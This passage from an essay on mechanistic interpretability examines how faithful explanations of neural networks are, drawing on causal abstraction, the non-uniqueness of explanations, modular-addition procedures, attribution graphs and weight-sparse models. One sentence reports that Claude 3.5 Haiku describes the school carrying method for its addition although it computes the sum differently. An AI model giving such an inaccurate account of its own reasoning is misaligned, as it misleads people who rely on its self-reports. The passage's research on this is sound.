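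That result depends on treating "x0 or x1" and "x1 or x0" as the same clause. If the order must also match, ε rises to 84.9 per cent. Ignoring the order is sensible, because the order doesn't affect the logic and has little effect on what the second layer does. But it is another decision about how finely to read the network, this time in the middle of the computation.

The first step also wasn't a perfect replacement, even though its list of clauses matched the network's perfectly. When the researchers translated the list back into activations and let the network finish, its answer changed for up to 4.2 per cent of formulas. The original activations contain details that the list leaves out, such as traces of earlier clauses, and these details sometimes affect the later layers.

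For the second step, the researchers compared two descriptions of the 34 units. In the simpler one, a unit is on if at least one assignment from a certain set satisfies the formula. The other uses decision trees, which can also represent assignments that make a unit less active. The table gives the upper limits for each.

| Test | Decision trees | Simpler description |
|---|---|---|
| The procedure gives the wrong on/off pattern for the 34 units | 18.2% | 30.9% |
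| The network's answer changes when the procedure replaces everything up to these units | 1.28% | 0.29% |
| The same replacement, without boosting the activations | 24.9% | 13.5% |

The 18.2 per cent in the first row is less serious than it looks, because the pattern counts as wrong if even one of the 34 units is wrong. If errors were independent, an error rate of about 0.6 per cent per unit would produce that figure.

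The decision trees predict which units are on better than the simpler description does (first row), but they preserve the answer less well (second row). *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* treats the difference in the second row as minor, and both figures are small. Still, a researcher who compared only outputs would have chosen the description that matches the network's internal states less well.

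The last row concerns the translation back into activations. The procedure records only whether a unit is on, meaning its activation is above 0.5. To get reliable answers, the researchers had to set the activation of every active unit to 2. Without this boost, the answers changed for a large share of formulas. How strongly a unit is on evidently affects the network's answers, and the procedure has no step that computes it.

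Any correct method is behaviourally faithful to a network that is nearly always right. An ordinary computer program for 2-SAT, for example, would always be right, so it would disagree with the network only where the network is wrong, on about 0.24 per cent of the test formulas. The program would match the network about as well as the simpler description does and better than the decision trees do, although it could be written without looking inside the network.

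The paper also applied its axioms to the procedure for modular addition, whose intermediate results are continuous numbers that rarely match exactly. When the researchers rounded the numbers in the middle step to one decimal place, they could not rule out a mismatch on every input. They then treated two states as equal if both had the same effect on everything that followed, and every mismatch disappeared. But the check was meant to compare internal states directly, and this definition compares only their effects. As the researchers acknowledge, this limits what the check can establish about the inside of the network.

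### How exact "without loss" has to be

Interpretability researchers disagree about what a readable version of a network must reproduce. The strictest view is that it should give the same output as the network for every input. This seems out of reach, because a network works with continuous quantities while readable code usually works with separate cases. Even two computers running the same network can produce slightly different outputs because of rounding.

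A more lenient view is that a readable version is faithful if it could replace the network without affecting accuracy. This permits rounding the weights and deleting any that do not affect accuracy. Supporters do not see this as settling for a rough approximation, and they point out that readable code can contain arithmetic and that people understand numerical methods quite well.

But unchanged accuracy is a weaker condition than agreement in outputs. Suppose a network answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions and gets 100 of them wrong. A replacement that gets a different 100 wrong has the same accuracy, but the two disagree on 200 questions. The disagreement may not matter to a user who just wants good answers, but it matters a great deal to someone who wants to know why the network made a particular mistake, because the replacement doesn't make that mistake.

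Dmitry Vaintrob argues in *Dmitry’s Koan* that we can only interpret a neural network "at a given scale of precision". His two extreme examples are predicting each word from the two or three before it, using a table of how often short word sequences occur, and trying to account for every accidental detail that training left in the weights.

The table of word sequences does surprisingly well on *loss*, a common measure that is lower the more probability a language model gives to the words that actually come next. Vaintrob notes that such a table can account for almost all of the improvement in loss between an untrained network and a large modern language model. Yet the table has a worse loss than GPT-1, OpenAI's first and much smaller GPT model, and nobody would accept it as an explanation of the large model.

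Suppose an untrained model spreads its probability evenly over 50,000 tokens, which gives it a loss of about 10.8. If the table of sequences has a loss of 4 and the trained model has a loss of 2, the table accounts for 6.8 of the 8.8 points of improvement, or 77 per cent. But a loss of 4 corresponds to giving the right token a probability of about 2 per cent, and a loss of 2 to about 14 per cent, so most of what makes the model useful comes from the last two points. Bushnaq, in *Lucius Bushnaq’s Shortform*, similarly warns that an account could miss half or even nine-tenths of a model's features and raise the loss by only a fraction of a point.

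Vaintrob lists several reasons why a good account should not match everything in the network. Training data contains flaws, such as dirt and camera faults in photographs of cats. The training examples are a random sample, and another sample would have led to different weights. Training also involves random choices. A network whose units replace negative numbers with zero can only build functions out of straight pieces, so it can only approximate a smooth curve. An account that gives the curve and explains the approximation seems better than one that lists every straight piece.

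Vaintrob thinks that requiring an account to explain everything that helps the network perform well is still too demanding, because networks can use spare capacity to memorise individual examples. Counting only what improves performance on new text does not help much, because memorisation can improve that too. If fans have copied a line from an obscure story into a few dozen web pages, for example, memorising it will help with new pages. Vaintrob sees a continuous range from such cases to general knowledge about, say, Paris, and would like researchers to state how far along that range their account is meant to reach.

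He suggests deliberately weakening the network. A researcher who has found a procedure would test it on degraded versions of the same network, such as copies saved earlier in training, and note how high the loss can go before the procedure stops fitting. In the comments on *Dmitry's Koan*, he recommends weakening the network as much as possible while the effect remains, to remove memorised details that interfere with the measurement. He compares this to heating hydrogen gas until its molecules break up, so that a physicist can study single atoms.

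A reader there asks why anyone who wants to understand the original network should study a weaker one. Vaintrob answers that the effect may appear in a purer form. Another reader worries that if an ability emerges only once a model reaches a certain size, weakening the model might remove the ability before the clutter. Vaintrob agrees that most effects in networks probably won't separate as cleanly as effects in physics do. A procedure that fits the weakened network closely could still omit interactions that affect the original network's answers.

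## When several traces fit the same network

Both procedures for the exclusive-or network passed every swap when we read the network's output coarsely, and only an exact reading ruled one out. Far more procedures might fit a trained network, and several might remain even after a finer reading. Someone who called one of them faithful would then have to explain why they chose it over the others.

### The triviality argument

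An older version of this worry concerns physical objects in general. The philosopher Hilary Putnam argued in 1988 that any ordinary object passes through enough distinct states to count as running any simple program that takes no input. Searle similarly claimed that the wall behind him contained so many moving molecules that some pattern of their movement must have the same structure as WordStar, a word processor of the time.

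Suppose the water in a kettle warms from 20 degrees to 50 and then to 80. Let 20 mean "the inputs are 1 and 0", 50 mean "h1 is 1 and h2 is 0", and 80 mean "the output is 1". The kettle now goes through the steps of the exclusive-or network in the right order, but the person who assigned the meanings did all the computing. With different meanings, the same temperatures would be the steps of another program.

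The philosopher David Chalmers replied that the mapping must also be correct about what would have happened in other circumstances. If the inputs had been 1 and 1, the network would have output 0. The list has no temperature for those inputs, and the water would have warmed up the same way whatever the inputs were. As Geiger and colleagues describe his view, the system must also have separate parts that affect one another as the parts of the computation do. The kettle fails this condition too, because a single temperature stands for both h1 and h2, so nobody can change one without changing the other.

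Interchange interventions apply this demand to neural networks by testing what happens when one internal value changes. But Chalmers's reply does not specify which mappings to allow, and Geiger and colleagues warn that lax rules could permit too many claims about what the parts of a system represent.

### Counting the explanations of tiny networks

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether only one explanation of a network passes the standard tests. They used networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their main example computes exclusive-or with two middle layers of three units each, and they searched it in two ways.

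Researchers searched for *circuits*, which are parts of a network that connect its inputs to its output. They kept a circuit if it still computed exclusive-or perfectly after they deleted everything outside it, and they found 85. Then they tried to interpret each unit as a logic gate, such as "and" or "or", that fitted the unit's activations and followed from the gates before it. This produced 45,543 interpretations in total, an average of about 536 per circuit.

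The other search began with a procedure and looked for units that could hold its intermediate values. A match counted only if every interchange intervention gave the result the procedure predicted. The researchers tried just two procedures on this network and found 159 matches, with some for each procedure.

One unit can have two interpretations. In the exclusive-or network from earlier, h1 is 0, 1, 1 and 2 for the four input pairs. Someone who sets the threshold between 0 and 1 will read h1 as "or", and someone who sets it between 1 and 2 will read it as "and". The "and" reading can't explain that network's outputs, because both units would then be off for (0, 0) and (0, 1), which have different outputs. A larger network may have another unit that distinguishes those inputs, and then both readings remain possible.

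Méloux and colleagues repeated the searches on networks with different numbers of units, each trained to compute one logic gate. The medians in the table leave out networks in which a search found nothing.

| | Starting from circuits | Starting from procedures |
|---|---|---|
| Median explanations, two units per middle layer | 38 | 8 |
| Median explanations, five units per middle layer | 910,000 | 3,700 |
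| Networks with exactly one explanation | None | Fewer than 2% |

Some of these explanations probably differ very little, because the circuit search kept every circuit that worked, even if it was just a smaller working circuit plus a useless connection. The search also missed some explanations, because it skipped the largest circuits and never considered a gate spread over several units. Near-duplicates cannot explain the result of the other search, in which two different procedures both got perfect scores on the same network.

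Networks that had to compute several gates at once had fewer explanations per gate, perhaps because they had less spare capacity. The number fell as gates were added, up to four, and showed no clear change beyond that.

Larger networks are impossible to search completely, so Méloux and colleagues searched part of one. They trained a network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, using two layers of 128 units followed by three layers of three units. The three small layers contained 3,209 working circuits. Each of these, combined with all the earlier layers, is a working circuit for the full network, so the full network has at least 3,209 too. The researchers accept that large language models may behave differently, but they think someone would have to show why the problem goes away.

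### Maps that can fit almost anything

When a variable is spread over several units, researchers have to convert the activations before making a swap. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) calls this conversion an *alignment map*. The earlier conversion of u and v into h1 and h2 was *linear*, since it used only addition, subtraction and halving. The definition of causal abstraction allows any reversible conversion, linear or not.

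Sutter and colleagues prove that this freedom makes the test empty. Their theorem has five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs can be listed one after another, even if the list never ends. This is true of texts and digital images.
2. No layer loses information, so two different inputs never produce the same activations.
3. At every layer, each possible output has some activations that would lead to it.
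4. The network has enough layers and units to hold the procedure's variables in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in each layer.
5. The network and the procedure give the same outputs.

If these are true, some alignment map makes every interchange intervention come out as the procedure predicts.

The exclusive-or network is a small example of this. In ordinary runs its middle layer has only three states, (h1, h2) = (0, 0), (1, 0) or (2, 1), when the input contains zero, one or two ones. An alignment map can relabel them as (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2), so that either number alone gives the count. For "(x1 or x2) and not (x1 and x2)", which failed some swaps when we read the output exactly, we can then read "and" from the first number, as true if it is 2, and "or" from the second, as true if it is 1 or 2.

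Suppose the base is (1, 1) and the value of "and" comes from the source (1, 0). The swap gives the pair (1, 2), which never occurs in an ordinary run, so the map can convert it into any unused activations, such as h1 = 1.5 and h2 = 0.25. The network then outputs 1.5 − 2 × 0.25 = 1, which matches the procedure's result, whereas the same swap without the map gave 2.

We can do this for every other mixed pair, and the procedure then passes all 16 swaps. But we have to know the procedure's output for each swap before we can choose the activations, so the map now contains the step that the test was supposed to find in the network.

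The general proof uses the same trick. The activations from ordinary runs form a list, and no list can contain every real number, so there are always unused activations that the map can use to give the right answer. But the trick can't recover information that a layer has lost. For example, the middle layer of the exclusive-or network has the same activations for (0, 1) and (1, 0), so no map could find x1 there. The proof also depends on numbers with unlimited digits, which no computer stores, so it doesn't settle what happens in practice.

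Sutter and colleagues therefore trained alignment maps on real networks, using reversible neural networks as the non-linear maps. One task was to supply the missing name in a sentence, as in the GPT-2 example, and the proposed procedure was again to find the repeated name and answer with the other. They tested language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. With a powerful enough map, the procedure scored 100 per cent, even on untrained models with random weights.

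These untrained models could not do the task, so the theorem doesn't cover them. The ability to do the task must have come from the map. A smaller network for comparing pairs of inputs gave a similar result, with scores above 80 per cent before training.

But one procedure for that smaller network began by copying the first input, and it stayed at about 50 per cent with every kind of map. Sutter and colleagues suspect that their maps were too small to extract this input, even though it seemed to be present in the activations. In practice, then, a flexible map can fit far too many procedures, but not all of them.

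### Ways to narrow the choice

One remedy is to allow only linear maps. In the 410-million-parameter model, scores with linear maps rose roughly in step with the model's own ability during training, whereas the most powerful non-linear map scored almost perfectly throughout. Sutter and colleagues see this as a reason to favour linear maps but admit that they cannot formally justify the preference. Linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so they too may have learned some of the task. They can also miss variables that a network uses, since some recurrent networks (which process a sequence one item at a time) appear to store sequences non-linearly.

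A researcher could instead choose the map from the trace to the network before running the test, for example by specifying which units hold which variable. Repeating the search on an untrained copy of the network would also help. If the copy scores just as well, the result is not evidence that training produced the procedure.

These precautions would have caught the perfect scores on random models, but would have left the thousands of explanations that Méloux and colleagues found, because those came from reading particular units without any flexible conversion.

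Another remedy is to require that the map work on new inputs. When Sutter and colleagues trained a map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with another, the map scored low. This is a good reason to reject the map, since the procedure is supposed to work for any names. But exclusive-or has only four possible input pairs, so an explanation that fits all four can be tested further only on slightly noisy versions of them.

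The remaining option is to prefer the shortest account. If we count the length of the map as well as the procedure, this favors "Count the ones, and subtract two if both are on" over "(x1 or x2) and not (x1 and x2)", whose map needs a list of special cases. The choice is less clear for explanations of trained networks. Méloux and colleagues report that simplicity could not single out one explanation in their experiments, and they ask whether one extra unit is a good reason to dismiss a completely different account. There is also no clear reason to expect the shortest account to be the true one, since training rewards a network for its outputs and not for having a short description.

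One can also stop requiring a unique explanation. Méloux and colleagues point out that an explanation can be useful for predicting or controlling a network even if others would do equally well. This doesn't much help someone who wants to know how the network actually reached its answer, because two procedures may produce the same output for different reasons.

### Whether success implies a single explanation

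Ayonrinde and Jaburi think that a well-trained network has one correct explanation. They call it the ur-explanation and measure faithfulness against it. They adapt the *no-miracles argument*, which Putnam made famous. In its original form, the argument is that our best scientific theories predict new observations so accurately that it would be a miracle if they were far from the truth. The theories are therefore probably close to the truth, and the things they describe, such as electrons, probably exist.

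Ayonrinde and Jaburi apply this reasoning to networks and then to explanations of networks:

1. Trained networks make accurate predictions about data they have never seen.
2. This would be miraculous if nothing inside them corresponded to the structure of the world.
3. So they contain real representations, and their ur-explanations are well defined and unique.
4. If a researcher's explanation accurately predicts the activations at each layer, including after interventions, this would be miraculous if the explanation were far from the ur-explanation.
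5. So an explanation that succeeds in this way is probably close to the ur-explanation.

The argument gives some reason to think that a successful network contains real structure worth looking for. It doesn't show that this structure has a unique description, because several descriptions could fit it equally well. Méloux and colleagues mention a comparable case in physics. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics start from different quantities but make identical predictions, so successful predictions cannot favour either version.

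The tiny networks are also a problem for the step from accurate prediction to the ur-explanation. Two procedures passed every intervention on the same exclusive-or network, and they can't both be its only correct explanation. A defender could reply that a network with four possible inputs hardly generalises, so its success isn't surprising. They could also require an explanation to predict the exact activations, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi do. This would eliminate many candidates, because the gates record only whether a unit is on or off. But the more exactly an explanation has to match the activations, the closer it comes to the arithmetic trace, which nobody disputes but few people find illuminating.

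The untrained language models show that a flexible map can learn to produce a perfect score on interventions, so such a score need not be a miracle. This damages the argument less than it might seem, because the map failed on new names and did not have to predict activations layer by layer. Ayonrinde and Jaburi themselves acknowledge that the statistical tests researchers run may be much too weak to establish that an explanation is faithful.

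### How hard it is to find a faithful circuit

We can choose the smallest circuit only if we can find it. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) studies how the work of finding it grows with the size of the network. The paper covers networks made of simple layers like those in the examples here. Such layers also form part of the models behind most chatbots.

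A *sufficient circuit* is a set of units that reproduces the network's output when everything else is removed. One version of the search problem is to find, for a single input, a sufficient circuit with at most a given number of units. Trying every set soon becomes impossible, since a network with 100 units has about 10<sup>30</sup> sets of units. Adolfi and colleagues prove that many versions of the problem are *NP-hard*, which means that no method can solve every case in polynomial time if P ≠ NP, as is widely believed.

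Networks with few layers are not necessarily easier to search. Many of the searches also remain hard even if we accept a circuit that is only close to the smallest, or a method that only usually gives the right answer.

Some less ambitious searches are feasible. One looks for a *quasi-minimal* circuit, which reproduces the output and contains at least one unit whose removal would change that output, but may also contain units it doesn't need. A search can start with the whole network and remove one unit at a time. The whole network gives the right output and an empty one does not, so removing some unit must change the output. The circuit just before the first such removal is quasi-minimal.

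The result depends on the order in which we remove units. If two units do the same job, whichever one we remove first will seem unnecessary and the other will seem essential. Adolfi and colleagues also define *necessary* circuits, made up of the units that all minimal sufficient circuits share. Reporting only those units would avoid an arbitrary choice, but it would leave out both units in this example, even though the network needs one of them.

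Hardness results of this kind concern the worst case. They don't rule out a method that works well on the networks people train, and a researcher can still find a useful circuit without knowing whether it is the smallest. Adolfi and colleagues defend the worst-case approach by arguing that nobody yet knows which features of trained networks would make the search easier. They also cite experiments in which current methods disagree with one another or find unfaithful circuits.

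Checking a circuit on one input can be much easier than finding the circuit, because a researcher only has to run it and compare its output with the network's. Checking it on every possible input may take far too many runs to complete, and a circuit that matches the network on all the tested inputs can still fail on others. Adolfi and colleagues think this difference between checking one input and checking all of them helps explain why some circuits in published experiments looked faithful at first and later turned out not to be.

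## Procedures recovered from trained networks and what they leave out

For a few small networks, researchers have found a procedure and tested it in detail. The best-known case is modular addition, which means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by a fixed number. Clocks use 12, so six hours after eight o'clock is two o'clock. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to do this with 113 instead of 12, and worked out from the weights how it found its answers.

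### Addition by turning round a circle

The network takes two numbers a and b, each from 0 to 112, and gives a score to each of the 113 possible answers. Nanda and colleagues trained it on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon got all of these right but did badly on the others. After about 10,000 rounds of training, it got nearly all of the others right too. It wasn't trained on those pairs, so it can't have been looking up memorised answers.

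The recovered procedure treats numbers as positions on a circle:

1. Choose a whole number k, called a *frequency*, and let w = 2πk/113. Turn a and b into the angles wa and wb, and find the cosine and sine of each.
2. Combine them to get the cosine and sine of the angle for the sum:  
cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)  
sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)
3. Give each possible answer c the score  
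cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc)
4. Do the same for a few other frequencies, add up the scores, and choose the answer with the highest total.

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 only when the angle is a whole number of turns. The angle w(a + b − c) is k(a + b − c)/113 turns. Since 113 is prime and k is smaller than 113, this is a whole number only if a + b − c is a multiple of 113. The only such c between 0 and 112 is the remainder we want.

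The procedure can be done by hand for 8 + 6 on a twelve-hour clock. With k = 1, each hour is 30 degrees, so 8 is at 240 degrees and 6 is at 180. Their cosines are −0.5 and −1, and their sines are −0.87 and 0. Step 2 gives a cosine of (−0.5)(−1) − (−0.87)(0) = 0.5 and a sine of (−0.87)(−1) + (−0.5)(0) = 0.87. These are the cosine and sine of 60 degrees, which is two o'clock. The table gives the scores of some possible answers for k = 1 and k = 5.

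| Possible answer | Score for k = 1 | Score for k = 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0.00 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 8 | −1.00 | −1.00 | −2.00 |

With only k = 1, the right answer scores 0.13 higher than its neighbours. Adding the second frequency increases the gap between the right answer and the highest-scoring wrong answer to 1. Extra frequencies matter more with 113 numbers, where a single frequency gives the right answer a score of 1 and the highest-scoring wrong answer 0.998. The trained network relied on five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and no other answer scores more than about 2.6.

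A person with a table of cosines could follow this procedure in about 1,150 multiplications, whereas one pass through the network takes more than 200,000. The school method, which adds 70 and 80 to get 150 and then subtracts 113 to get 37, is far shorter than either. It gives the same answer as the network whenever the network is right, but the network never computes the intermediate sum, 150.

### How well the circle procedure fits

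Nanda and colleagues tested the procedure partly through *ablation*, removing or replacing part of a network and measuring the effect. The table shows how the loss changed, where lower is better. Spreading the probability evenly over all 113 answers would give a loss of about 4.7.

| Change to the network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00000024 |
| Replace 433 of the 512 middle-layer units with simple formulas in sines and cosines | 0.00000025 |
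| Keep only the parts of the units' activations that represent the cosine and sine of the sum | 0.00000006 |
| Remove everything except the five frequencies from the final scores | 0.00000007 |
| Remove the ten quantities that the procedure reads from the middle layer | 5.27 |

The last row is strong evidence that the network depends on what the procedure describes. The ten quantities are a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies, and without them the network does worse than uniform guessing. Removing any one of these frequencies from the final scores also raises the loss significantly, while removing any other frequency does no harm.

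The two lower losses in the middle of the table mean that simplifying the network makes it slightly better at addition, so the original network must also contain something that slightly interferes with addition. An exact copy would have to reproduce that interference. The procedure's formula accounts for 95 per cent of the variation in the network's scores, so a person who followed it would not arrive at exactly the same scores.

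The procedure also omits some of the network's steps. It multiplies one cosine by another, but a layer of units can only multiply activations by fixed weights, so it cannot do this directly. The network approximates the products through its nonlinearities and through *attention*, the operation that moves information between tokens. The sine and cosine formulas describe the output of most units, but 79 units do not fit them well. Three years later, the first question in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) was still how a trained network combines these waves into exact addition. The paper offered an answer for two-layer networks without attention.

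### A different procedure for the same sums

*The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) calls the procedure above the Clock and reports that networks with a similar structure often prefer another one, the Pizza. The Pizza procedure also places the numbers on a circle, but it averages the two points instead of multiplying their cosines and sines. If the points are at angles α and β, their average is

cos((α − β)/2) × (cos((α + β)/2), sin((α + β)/2))

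The midpoint between the two numbers therefore lies on a line through the centre at half the angle of their sum, and doubling that angle gives the answer. On the twelve-hour clock, 8 is at 240 degrees and 6 is at 180, so the midpoint is at 210 degrees. Doubling this gives 420 degrees, which is one full turn plus 60 degrees, or two o'clock again.

Averaging is easy for a network, but it fails when two numbers are opposite each other on the clock. The midpoint of 8 and 2, for example, is the centre of the circle, which has no direction. With 113 numbers, no two are exactly opposite, but some pairs come close. Other frequencies help because they place the same pair differently. The scores still depend on how far apart the two numbers are, which is not true of the Clock procedure, so researchers can distinguish the two procedures even when every answer is the same.

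According to *The Clock and the Pizza*, networks switch abruptly between the Clock and Pizza procedures as researchers change layer width or attention strength. Many networks run several imperfect copies of the Pizza procedure at once, and some learn more complicated solutions. A procedure recovered from one network is therefore weak evidence of how another network performs the same task.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that one abstract algorithm covers the variants. The earlier work it reviews found large differences among them. One-layer transformers used a handful of frequencies, whereas simple networks without attention used about half as many frequencies as there are numbers, or about 56 for addition modulo 113. A description general enough to cover both the Clock and the Pizza has to leave open whether the network multiplies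 or averages. It may be enough to show what the networks have in common, but a person working through the computation would not know which operation to do next.

### Replacement models

Language models are harder to interpret than networks that only add numbers. One unit often responds to several unrelated things, possibly because the model has more concepts to represent than units. In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic therefore replaced many of the units with ones that are easier to interpret.

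A transformer alternates between attention layers and layers that process each token's position separately. The latter work much like the exclusive-or network. A *transcoder* is a separate network trained to reproduce their outputs, and its units are called *features*. It has many more features than the original layers have units, but a penalty during training keeps most of them inactive at any moment. In the version that Ameisen and colleagues used, a feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and every later one. Researchers name a feature by looking at the texts that activate it and the words it promotes.

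A *replacement model* is the original model with the transcoder in place of those layers. Ameisen and colleagues built replacement models for a small 18-layer research model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic released in 2024. The largest transcoder for the small model had 10 million features, with an average of about 88 active per token. The largest for Haiku had 30 million, with an average of about 235 active per token.

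The best replacement for the small model chose the same next token as the original in 50 per cent of cases. The test used only tokens that the original predicted correctly but with less than 80 per cent confidence, so agreement on ordinary text is probably higher. Still, a person who carried out the replacement's steps would often produce a different token from the original. Each layer of the replacement introduces a small error, which carries into the next layer's inputs.

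To explain an output on a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues make two changes to the replacement model. They add an *error node*, which is the difference between the original layer's output and the transcoder's output. They also fix the *attention patterns*, which determine how much information each position takes from the others, and some scaling factors at their values in the original model. The corrected replacement reproduces every output of the original exactly on that prompt.

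The error nodes guarantee that agreement, so it is not evidence for the features. A transcoder that reconstructed nothing would also give the exact output, because the error nodes would supply everything it missed. The evidence for the features depends on how much of the computation they account for and whether changing one has the effect that the replacement model predicts.

### Reading an attribution graph

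An *attribution graph* shows how features, input tokens and error nodes lead to an output. The strength of an arrow from one feature to another is the first feature's activation times the weight between them. If the activation is 2 and the weight is 0.4, the arrow contributes 0.8. The strengths of all the arrows into a feature add up to its total input, which determines whether and how strongly it is active. This addition works only because the attention patterns are fixed.

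In one example, the prompt introduces a fictional "National Digital Analytics Group" and gives the first letter of its acronym, N, which the model completes with "DAG". In the graph, features for "Digital" activate features for putting D first, features for "Analytics" activate features for putting A second, and those for "Group" do the same for G. These lead to features that promote the whole token "DAG". When the researchers reversed the sign of the "Digital" or "Analytics" features, the features for a word beginning with "DA" became weaker, as expected from the graph.

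A person could follow these steps, but the diagram is a small part of the full graph, which can have millions of arrows even for a short prompt. Researchers remove the parts with little influence and then group similar features by hand. The next table gives figures for another acronym. *Completeness* is roughly the share of the important inputs that comes from the remaining features rather than from error nodes or removed parts.

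| Nodes kept | Completeness |
|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

A trace with 27 nodes can be read in one sitting, but it omits more than 40 per cent of what matters. The simplified diagrams omit even more, including dull but necessary parts such as features that activate when the prompt is a maths problem. Ameisen and colleagues deliberately do not score the diagrams for this reason.

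In Claude 3.5 Haiku's graph for 36 + 59, one path computes the sum's last digit, 5, from the final digits 6 and 9. Other paths estimate the size of the sum, for example as around 92. Together, the last digit and the estimate are enough to pick 95. This process resembles neither the Clock procedure nor the school method of carrying the one, but the model describes the school method when asked how it got the answer.

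The path for the last digit needs an intermediate stage, for a reason that also applies to other networks. Suppose a unit should respond to every pair of numbers that adds up to 5 and to no others, and its input is the sum of one contribution from each number. The inputs for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 have the same total as the inputs for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, because both totals contain the same four contributions. If the unit is active for the first two pairs, it must also be active for at least one of the other two, although neither adds up to 5. The model therefore uses features for particular combinations, such as "one number ends in 6 and the other in 9", before it reaches features for the sum.

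Ameisen and colleagues checked the graph by suppressing features. The graph predicted which path each suppression would disrupt, but not always the model's new answer. When they suppressed "ends in 6", the model answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9 in the last column. By the same logic, suppressing "ends in 9" should give 92, but the model answered 91.

A broader test had a similar result. Changes to the corrected replacement model and to the original had reasonably similar effects one layer later, but the effects diverged further with each layer. The transcoder can also merge steps that are separate in the original model. In a replacement with a separate transcoder for each layer, an analogy about capitals produced a chain of seven steps, all through features for Copenhagen. The cross-layer version reduced the chain to features in the first layer. The shorter trace is easier to read, but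 it is wrong about the original model's steps if the original model does pass the information through several stages.

### Where the graphs fail

Because the graphs hold attention patterns fixed, they don't show why the model moved information from one place to another. If a text says "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally" and a later sentence stops at "Aunt", the model predicts "Sally". The graph shows that the prediction came from the earlier "Sally", but not that the model attended to that word because "Aunt" came just before it. For a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph shows the model copying the letter of the option it had marked as correct, but not how it determined that 1945 was right. Ameisen and colleagues call their graphs essentially useless in many cases of this kind.

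A graph also shows only active features, although an answer can depend on a feature staying inactive. Haiku has features for declining to answer, and features for well-known people suppress them. To explain why the model answers a question about a famous athlete, a trace has to include these suppressed features. Researchers can add inactive features to a graph, but they first have to guess which of millions to add.

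Even an active feature can be mislabelled. Few subjects allow a label to be checked on every case, but two-digit addition has only 10,000 problems, so the researchers could test each feature on all of them. They found that they had mislabelled several. For example, they had thought that a feature for "6 and 9" was a feature for any sum ending in 5.

Anthropic's method gave satisfying insight on only about a quarter of prompts, according to a second-hand summary by Knowledge Atlas. This suggests that published examples, which researchers choose from the successes, are unrepresentative. The figure doesn't measure how much of the model's behaviour the graphs explain, because whether an insight is satisfying is a matter of judgement. Neuronpedia reports that researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations have since replicated and extended the method.

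### Networks trained to be readable

One can also train a model to be easier to read from the start, instead of making a readable copy of a finished one. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI did this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). After each training step, they set most of the weights to zero, keeping only the largest in each part of the model. In their sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each unit had only a few connections for a reader to follow.

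The models learned to predict Python code, and the researchers tested them on 20 simple tasks, each with two possible continuations. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that could still do the task with everything outside the circuit fixed at its average activation. The circuit usually had to reach a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right continuation a probability of about 86 per cent. These circuits were about one-sixteenth the size of those in ordinary (*dense*) models that predicted code equally well. Removing the circuits while leaving the rest of the model intact severely damaged performance.

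One circuit decides whether to end a piece of quoted text with a single or a double quotation mark. It has 12 nodes and 9 connections, and it works as follows:

1. One unit becomes active at any opening quotation mark. Another has a positive value for a double mark and a negative value for a single one.
2. An attention component uses the first unit to find the opening mark and copies the second unit's value to the end of the text, where it selects the matching mark.

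A person could follow this procedure with only a list of token numbers, since the opening mark is always one of two known tokens. No step requires the reader to recognise anything complicated. However, the four main components have 41 connections to the rest of the model, and only 9 take part in this task. The circuit doesn't describe what the other 32 are for.

Another circuit, with 7 nodes and 4 connections, determines whether to close one list or a list inside another list. It detects opening brackets, averages the detector's value over all the tokens so far, and checks whether the average exceeds a threshold. Suppose the detector gives 1 for an opening bracket and 0 for anything else, and the threshold is 0.15. Two brackets among 10 tokens average 0.2, so the model correctly treats the list as nested, but two among 40 average only 0.05, so it wrongly treats the list as simple.

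Gao and colleagues used the circuit to predict this mistake, then found it in the full model. Dense models of similar ability made it too. The successful prediction is better evidence than agreement on correct answers, because someone who only knew how to count brackets would have had no reason to expect the mistake.

Gao and colleagues chose the three circuits they interpreted by hand for their apparent simplicity, and each took a researcher about a day. If the total number of weights stays the same, setting more of them to zero makes the model easier to read but worse at predicting code. A larger model can improve both, but the researchers could not yet keep circuits readable in models with more than tens of millions of nonzero weights. They call sparse models extremely inefficient to train and run, and think they are unlikely ever to match the best dense models.

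They also tried to use a sparse model to explain a dense one. They trained the two with *bridges*, which translate activations between the models at each layer, so a computation can start in one model and continue in the other. The results were preliminary. If the method works on larger models, the sparse model would be another kind of replacement model, and, as with the others, researchers would need to check that its steps match the original's.

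*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that people can explain a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models one by one, but not the weights of dense models. An arithmetic trace of a sparse model might therefore be partly readable as it stands, because many of its multiplications would be meaningful individually.

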